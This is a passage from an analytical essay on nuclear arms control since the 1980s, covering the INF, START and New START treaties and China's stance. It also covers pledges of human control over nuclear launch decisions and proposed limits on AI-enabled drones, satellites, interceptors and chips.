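The deadlock lasted only a few months. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped linking a deal on medium-range missiles to the Strategic Defense Initiative, and that December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which their countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. In 1989 Moscow also dropped its demand for a new agreement on defences before it would cut long-range weapons. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in July 1991, when the Strategic Defense Initiative had still not produced a usable weapon. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules.

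One reason for the change was that Soviet scientists had come to think cheap countermeasures would defeat a defence in space. The physicist Andrei Sakharov called such a defence a "Maginot line in space" two weeks before Gorbachev's announcement. Another reason was political. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, points out that the treaties of the 1970s capped launchers without reducing warheads, whereas later ones required large cuts. The shift coincided with better relations, and both governments decided they could be secure with fewer weapons. The treaties probably also improved relations, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

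Moscow also protected itself against misjudging the technology by declaring that it could leave START I if the United States left the ABM Treaty. A right to leave a treaty removes much of the reason to delay signing it. Suppose a treaty saves a government 1 unit a year and the effect of a new technology will become clear in ten years. A government that signs now saves 10 units over that time. It can then decide whether to stay, knowing as much as a government that waited.

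Waiting could still be better than signing if refusing to sign won concessions, or if withdrawing later left a country too little time to respond to a new threat. START I required six months' notice of withdrawal, but a country can't rebuild thousands of destroyed missiles in six months. A right to withdraw therefore protects a government better if it accepts a cap near its current numbers than if it makes deep cuts.

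### The American exit of 2002

President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in June 2002. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a paper from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, attributes this to his wish to build a limited missile defence, which the treaty didn't allow. The interceptors were still being tested, and this is the clearest case of a government abandoning a limit to keep its options open on an immature technology.

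But Bush was willing to limit nuclear weapons. Three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, he and President Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which limited each country to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. A government can evidently keep its freedom to develop a technology and still accept a cap on warheads.

The American exit from the ABM Treaty still harmed arms control. The day after it took effect, Russia abandoned START II, and with it the ban on multiple warheads for land-based missiles. In March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as an answer to the exit. They included the Poseidon drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile that NATO calls Skyfall. Both can avoid missile defences, which fits Putin's explanation, but prestige and the interests of Russia's weapons designers may also have played a part.

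The next treaty, New START, covered another of the new weapons, a hypersonic glider called Avangard, because it rides on a type of ballistic missile that the treaty already counted. Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in 2019. Poseidon and Skyfall needed no such missile, so New START didn't limit them, and American officials later gave these two weapons as a reason for not keeping the treaty's limits. Russia's reaction to the decision to develop missile defence therefore made later agreement harder, even though neither government had refused a cap on warheads so that it could first see how the defence turned out.

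### New START from 2010 to its expiry

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010. It capped deployed warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Its preamble acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons are connected, but the treaty left the United States free to build more interceptors. Russia stated, as it had with START I, that it might withdraw if American defences grew too much.

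New START allowed one extension of five years. Officials in Donald Trump's first administration had wanted an agreement that included China. President Biden took office in January 2021 and extended the treaty about two weeks later. Missile defence and AI were no better understood than they had been a month earlier, so the change of president is the obvious explanation for the extension.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Inspections and data exchanges did not resume, but Russia and the United States both said they would respect the treaty's numerical limits. *Expiration of New START*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), argues that the treaty was effectively dead after the suspension.

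In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for at least a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Chatham House suggests that his main motive was to save money for the war. The offer didn't include inspections or Russia's new weapons. Some Western analysts opposed it, and the Finnish institute thought that keeping the limits would harm NATO's security.

Trump let New START expire on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, he called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". In *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, Albertson (2026) recalls a report from that morning that the United States and Russia had agreed to act in good faith and spend six months discussing an update.

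Concern about China explains the refusal of a one-year cap better than waiting for technology does. A government that wants more warheads to deter China as well as Russia gives something up by accepting even a short freeze. The cap would have left both parties free to develop AI, interceptors and sensors. It would also have ended long before anyone could build the forces for a disarming strike, which Pimpale thinks would take at least two years even with a large lead in AI.

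Some restraint may have outlasted the treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry first said neither country was still bound by the limits. A week later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament Russia would keep to them as long as the United States did, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia says it will stick to limits of expired nuclear treaty*. He expected Washington to do so but didn't explain why. Without inspections, each side must monitor the other with satellites and spies, which can count missiles much more easily than the warheads inside them.

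The first meeting of the American, Russian and Chinese presidents as a group, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, produced no limits on nuclear forces either. The three promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no timetable, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, noted in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

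### The reasons officials give

The table compares recent official statements about nuclear limits.

| Government | Main obstacles, according to its officials | Do they mention AI? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China's build-up; Russia's short-range and new nuclear weapons; Russian violations | No |
| Russia | American missile defence and hostile policies; no formal reply to Putin's offer | No |
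| China | Much larger American and Russian arsenals; missile defence; American missiles based near China | Yes, as one of several destabilising technologies |

In *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, delivered in Geneva the day after New START expired, DiNanno (2026) said that the treaty had covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile and none of China's. He added that the treaty's expiry freed the United States to enlarge its forces and develop new shorter-range nuclear weapons. In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, Secretary of State Rubio wrote that China's nuclear expansion had made treaties with Russia alone obsolete.

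Neither man mentioned AI, autonomous systems or quantum computing. DiNanno came closest when he objected to Poseidon, which is a drone, but he called it a torpedo and objected to it as a nuclear weapon outside the treaty. He didn't suggest that progress in autonomy was a reason to delay an agreement.

The technology that Russian officials cite is missile defence. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) says that American defences put the treaty under pressure and gave Russia grounds for "compensatory measures" outside it. It doesn't mention AI or quantum computing. Xi and Putin also criticised Trump's planned missile shield in a joint statement in May 2026, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026).

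China's government comes closest to linking AI with nuclear arms control. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from its State Council Information Office, says that missile defence and military uses of space, cyberspace and AI are changing the balance between offence and defence. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that the white papers of 1995 and 2005 had no chapter on such fields.

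However, the Chinese government's main condition for nuclear limits is that the countries with the largest arsenals first make "drastic and substantive reductions". It doesn't say that limits must wait until AI matures, and it calls for international rules on military AI now. The sections on nuclear weapons and missile defence don't mention quantum computing.

### Whether China is waiting to become less vulnerable

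Another possible explanation for China's refusal is that it won't accept limits until more of its forces could survive an attack, because a cap agreed today might lock in its vulnerability. CSIS's model of a strike on China predicted that few of its silo missiles and mobile launchers would survive, and the white paper lists survivability, early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving. But the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds that the white paper gives only a limited explanation of the build-up, so this explanation is mostly inferred from what China is building.

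If this explanation is correct, China is waiting to finish its own construction programme more than to see what AI can do. It could accept a cap once it had enough launchers, submarines and warning satellites, even if nobody yet knew how well AI could find them. The wait for construction would also depend on AI only if Chinese planners kept raising their estimate of what was enough because they expected American sensors to improve.

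China's stated reason is simpler, and Trump's account of an offer from Beijing gives it some support. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that Chinese officials had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. The American stockpile was about 3,700 warheads in 2025, so that cut would leave about 1,700, still nearly three times China's roughly 620. If Trump's account is accurate, China asked for a specific reduction in warheads, not for time to see how a technology develops. Trump said deep cuts would be "a hard thing" for him to accept.

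The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement before the summit left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make cuts before China joins arms control. The timing would be odd if China were determined to wait for AI before negotiating, because AI was advancing faster than ever, but one omission isn't a change of policy.

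Chatham House describes a slightly different Chinese position, in which China will not talk until it has as many weapons as its rivals. It argues that this approach can never work, because the United States aims to be able to strike its rivals' nuclear forces and would enlarge its own arsenal if China's grew. If so, China would do better to talk without waiting for parity.

### The political explanation

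The lack of limits may have little to do with future technology. Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as the key obstacles to extending arms control with Russia. It accepts that governments want flexibility while they are adopting a new technology, but thinks people often overstate this obstacle. Armed forces absorb AI slowly, so governments would have years to adapt an agreement made now.

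The dates of broken-off talks support the political explanation, and neither Washington nor Beijing blamed a new technology for ending them. Washington ended its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. China and the United States discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Having three rivals also makes warhead numbers harder to agree on. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia wants as many as the United States. If Russia and the United States each have 1,550, China can have none. The same is true at any other level, so all three can agree only if one of them relaxes its demand. The US government hasn't formally demanded equality with both rivals together, but some American strategists want a larger arsenal to counter both.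 Russia further complicates agreement by asking to include Britain and France.

Political hostility alone evidently doesn't prevent arms limits, though. Two weeks before the Moscow summit of 1972, the United States mined the main harbour of North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming, and Brezhnev still signed both agreements. The difference today may be that Washington wants China included, while in 1972 two countries with roughly comparable forces could settle the matter themselves.

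Politics and technology are not fully separate. Russia's distrust of the United States comes partly from the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and CSBA lists both that withdrawal and worsening relations as causes of the decline in arms control. Missile defence has shaped the bargaining for over fifty years, but there is no comparable public evidence that AI, autonomous systems or quantum computing has done so.

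### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The history of multiple warheads shows that public statements are a poor guide to private motives. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that seeking a decisive advantage would be extremely dangerous, but in the same briefing he described the advantage the new technology gave America. Transcripts of private meetings show how much he and Nixon wanted to regain superiority, but historians could not read them until decades later.

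The most useful records today would be negotiating instructions and the studies governments use to decide how many warheads they need. If planners raised the number because of what AI might do to submarines or launchers by 2040, and officials then rejected a cap for that reason, this would directly support the claim about waiting. If planners raised it only because China had built more silos, this would support the three-way rivalry explanation.

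Such documents will probably stay secret for a long time, so conduct matters more for now.

| What might happen | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| A ceasefire in Ukraine or a new American president leads to a cap while AI is still advancing quickly | Politics |
| Relations improve, but a government still rejects even a short cap that it could easily leave | Waiting for technology |
| China accepts a cap after large American cuts | China's stated reason |
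| China accepts a cap without American cuts, once its new forces are in service | Vulnerability |
| Russia accepts new nuclear limits in return for a cap on American interceptors | Fear of missile defence |

A deal that followed several of these changes at once would be harder to interpret, and the order of events would matter. If negotiators agreed on numbers soon after a ceasefire but before any new evidence about AI, a breakthrough in understanding the technology could not have caused the agreement.

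## Whether states will limit the new technologies themselves

Governments could also limit AI and autonomous systems themselves, not only the nuclear weapons that these technologies might threaten. Nuclear-armed states have come closest to agreeing to limit one narrow use of AI, the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They have agreed on nothing comparable for the sensors, drones and interceptors that a disarming strike would need.

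### Why some weapons bans last

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present and found that success depends on whether governments want the limit and whether it is workable. Governments want a limit when they care more about keeping the weapon from their rivals than about having it themselves. For the limit to be workable, states need a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't, the practical ability to comply, some way to check on one another, and few enough parties to reach agreement. A weapon's military value matters most. States have mostly given up poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are much more useful.

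In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers intended to blind people permanently, and the ban has held. Scharre and Lamberth admit it isn't obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed. But armies gave up little, because they may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy temporarily. The rule is also simple, and because it depends on what a weapon is for, new technology doesn't create a loophole. By contrast, the Hague conference of 1899 banned poison gas only in projectiles, and in the First World War Germany released it from canisters instead.

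The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can limit a weapon before it matures. It is a poor guide to whether they would limit AI that could find submarines, because states could still use dazzlers in place of blinding lasers, while no substitute for the AI would give a navy the same advantage.

AI is also hard to define. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise to use "no AI" in war to what a promise to use no industry would have been in the late nineteenth century. Governments did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and might restrict particular uses of AI in the same way. Limits on first-strike tools would be easier to agree on because they would need only a few parties. Washington and Moscow could accept complicated treaties partly because only two countries were involved, and because the treaties covered what each side built in peacetime rather than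 how it fought.

In wartime, states show restraint mostly because they fear an enemy will respond in kind. That fear would do little to restrain a government attempting a disarming strike, since it expects its victim to be unable to respond. A limit that protects a deterrent therefore has to work before a war, by keeping states from building the means of attack.

### Promises about the launch decision

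In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Paul Dean, a State Department official, later said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. The table draws mainly on the Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

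| Date | Who | Form | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Joint paper | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States, China | Written accounts of a meeting | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2025 | China | White paper | "all relevant weapons systems" |
| February 2026 | India | Speech | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
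| 2026 | Russia | National report | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| May 2026 | United States | National report | "informing and executing" the president's decisions |
| November 2026 | United States, China | Spoken account by an American official | "any military decisions" that advanced AI makes |

Pakistan has also endorsed the principle. The fact sheet lists no such pledge from Israel or North Korea.

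The joint promise of 2022 covers actions that inform a decision, so it could apply to an AI system used to warn a president that an attack is under way, while the American and Chinese sentence of 2024 covers only the decision itself. A US law for the 2025 fiscal year requires human action in carrying out the president's decisions, and Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* notes that the law allows AI in early warning. In 2024 Russia opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define them.

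The 2024 sentence came from a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima, and neither signed a joint text. The US version appears in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's official summary echoed it. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries.

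### The UN vote of 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command networks, including those that use AI. Its legally non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

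The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The opponents didn't necessarily reject the principle. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), made also on behalf of Britain and the United States, objects that the text neglects AI's potential benefits, then repeats the three countries' promise of human control. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that China's reasoning was similar. Russia called it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear states had done so. Its objection was about who should discuss the subject first, so it doesn't support the claim that states are waiting for the technology to mature.

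Pakistan made the objection most relevant to a first strike. It argued that the resolution left out risks from AI beyond command networks.

The United States gave a broader reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general, which it had supported a year earlier. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States feared a system of "centralized control over a critical technology". A government that feared this would probably still object after the technology matured.

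Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to call for human control of weapons. On 4 December 2026, WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported a similar appeal from the 75 states committed to abolishing nuclear weapons.

### The talks of late 2026

After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. Neither limits any system, though the channel could help the two governments deal with an accident.

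Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

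Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 sentence because it isn't confined to nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because a human could be "involved" by approving each target or just by switching a system on, and it is unclear whether following a submarine counts as a major military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Until one of them does, the 2024 sentence is the firmer commitment, since both governments put it in writing.

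Separate UN talks deal with autonomous weapons. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the talks ended in November with a commitment to develop rules by 2028. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers left it unclear whether the rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Rules on lethal weapons would presumably not cover an unarmed drone that follows a submarine and reports its position.

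### What human control leaves out

Even if every nuclear state kept its promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions, an attacker could still use AI to locate mobile launchers, send drones after submarines and guide interceptors towards the missiles that survived its first strike.

In the threshold formula, human control mainly reduces q, the chance that a rival attacks, because it makes an accidental launch less likely. It barely changes p, the chance that a disarming strike succeeds. The table shows the difference for an attacker that would lose 1,000 from retaliation or from being attacked, and 1 from striking itself.

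| Situation | p | q | Gain needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 90% | 4% | 68 |
| Better human control | 90% | 3% | 79 |
| Limits on sensors and interceptors | 50% | 4% | 922 |

*Illustrative figures.*

The promises also allow nuclear forces to use AI heavily. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission because it helps analyse vast streams of data. Shanahan worries about this kind of influence on commanders.

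A strict promise would rule out automatic retaliation, which could slightly help an attacker. It is probably still worth having, since an automatic system could start a war by mistake. But a government that feels vulnerable has a reason to keep its promise vague. Russia's phrase "a decisive role" may leave room for a system like Perimeter.

### Limits on the tools of a first strike

Some proposals would protect command networks, including Péczeli's proposed promise not to hack them. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions in command systems from leading to nuclear escalation. He worries that autonomous weapons could attack sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke retaliation. Firebreaks could help prevent unintended escalation, but a government planning a disarming strike would remove them.

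States could base rules for drones on behaviour that others can see. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how autonomous surface vessels should act near other ships. Missile submarines are a harder case, because a state can't complain about a drone near its hidden submarine without revealing the submarine's position. States could instead protect the waters around submarine bases, whose locations are well known.

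A rule keeping drones away from submarine bases would make trailing much harder. At a narrow harbour mouth, one drone might be enough to meet every departing submarine. If drones had to stay 200 km from a base on an open coast, a submarine could leave the zone anywhere along a 628 km half-circle. Covering that line would take about 105 drones if each could detect a submarine within 3 km. Crewed attack submarines could still wait closer to the base unless the rule covered them too.

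The United States would probably object. It has more to gain from following Chinese submarines than China has from following American ones, and it would not want to close waters now open to all ships. China might be more interested, but it is building its own drones and undersea surveillance network.

Limiting surveillance would conflict with another aim of arms control, since states rely on satellites to count one another's missiles. A limit could still allow occasional pictures but prevent continuous tracking. To destroy a moving launcher, an attacker with an hour-old picture needs over 20 times as many warheads as one watching it live. A cap on radar satellites could keep the intervals between pictures long. But armies also want these satellites for conventional war, and a state could get around the cap by buying pictures from companies or borrowing an ally's satellites.

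Interceptors are the easiest of these tools to limit, and a cap on their number also limits how much AI can improve missile defence. If better software raised each interceptor's chance of success from 55 to 95 per cent, the 44 American interceptors would stop about 42 warheads on average instead of 24. If each interceptor can destroy only one warhead, they could never stop more than 44, however good the software, so a rival with 60 surviving warheads would know that at least 16 would get through.

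The next table compares the four limits by what a rival could observe and how quickly a state could break them.

| Limit | What a rival could observe | Time needed to break it |
|---|---|---|
| No hacking of command networks | Only the intrusions it discovers | None |
| Drones stay 200 km from submarine bases | Drones that its coastal sensors detect | 20 hours at 10 km/h |
| Cap on radar satellites | Satellites in orbit | Months or years |
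| Cap on interceptors | Silos, ships and satellites | 3 to 5 years for a large field, by Pimpale's estimate |

A limit that takes years to break gives a rival time to disperse its launchers or build more of them. By this measure, a traditional cap on missile interceptors is worth more than a promise about hacking. The main obstacle is that the United States wants more interceptors and withdrew from the last treaty that capped them.

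### Inspecting software

Nuclear inspectors can use physical measurements to tell weapons apart. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No similar measurement exists for AI. Researchers are studying what goes on inside neural networks, but their methods can't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

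A government could let inspectors examine its software, but this might show a rival where the software is weak. The government could also install a different version after the inspectors left. Replacing software on a thousand drones is much quicker than building a thousand missiles. Scharre and Lamberth think continuous monitoring, or building the permitted functions into hardware, might eventually solve this problem. Until then, they consider inspections a weak safeguard.

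One proposal is to limit features that are visible from outside, such as a machine's size, range or payload, even if the worry is its software. An agreement could ban uncrewed submarines above a certain length or range without mentioning AI. The ban would cover drones big enough to follow a submarine for weeks, but also equally large ones that carry supplies or map the seabed.

None of this helps with the promises states have already made. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a rival probably couldn't observe AI's role in nuclear command, so states have to take one another's word for it.

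Fujimoto and Benz conclude that now may not be the time for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They would start with measures that make military AI more transparent. Their conclusion, like Williams's remark about maturity, is about limits on AI, not caps on warheads.

### Guarantees built into chips

Advanced AI needs powerful chips, which few factories can make. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting each important AI chip with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This "guarantee processor" could prove what the AI chip had done or limit what it could do.

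Rivals would first have to trust the device. An American design might contain a hidden weakness, and some have speculated that the US National Security Agency put such weaknesses into two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design the device together, or that two blocs each supply a processor for it. The device would lock if the two processors gave different results, so each bloc could trust it without trusting the other's processor, though both would have to trust the case around it.

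Inspectors would also monitor the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they test a random one in every 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of n compromised devices is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Compromised devices | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This would work much better against large-scale cheating than against a few altered chips. Other checks would improve the odds of detection, such as registering chip factories and data centres and having intelligence agencies look for violations. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing would probably escape the system, but they expect it to govern the most powerful AI models.

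Registering AI chips may not be enough to protect a nuclear deterrent. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, but a finished program that looks for missile launchers in satellite pictures might need far fewer. A state could run it on unregistered chips, or on older ones made before registration began. Registration therefore looks better suited to slowing a state's progress toward an AI lead that could transform military research than to ruling out a tracking program.

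Suppose the United States wanted to assure China that a registered data centre was not helping to hunt Chinese launchers. The guarantee processors could confirm that only approved programs had run there, but the two governments would still have to agree on which programs to approve. That would be hard, because software that can find a nuclear launcher can probably also find a tank or check compliance with a cap on missiles. The pictures a program analysed might show its purpose better than the program itself, but China would then need proof of which pictures the Americans had used, and American intelligence agencies would be very reluctant to provide it.

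A more practical guarantee might cap a military data centre's total computing power, which would reveal less about what the centre was doing. But the cap would also restrict harmless work, and China would have to judge how much computing was too much. That threshold would keep falling as programs became more efficient, so the two governments would have to renegotiate it regularly.
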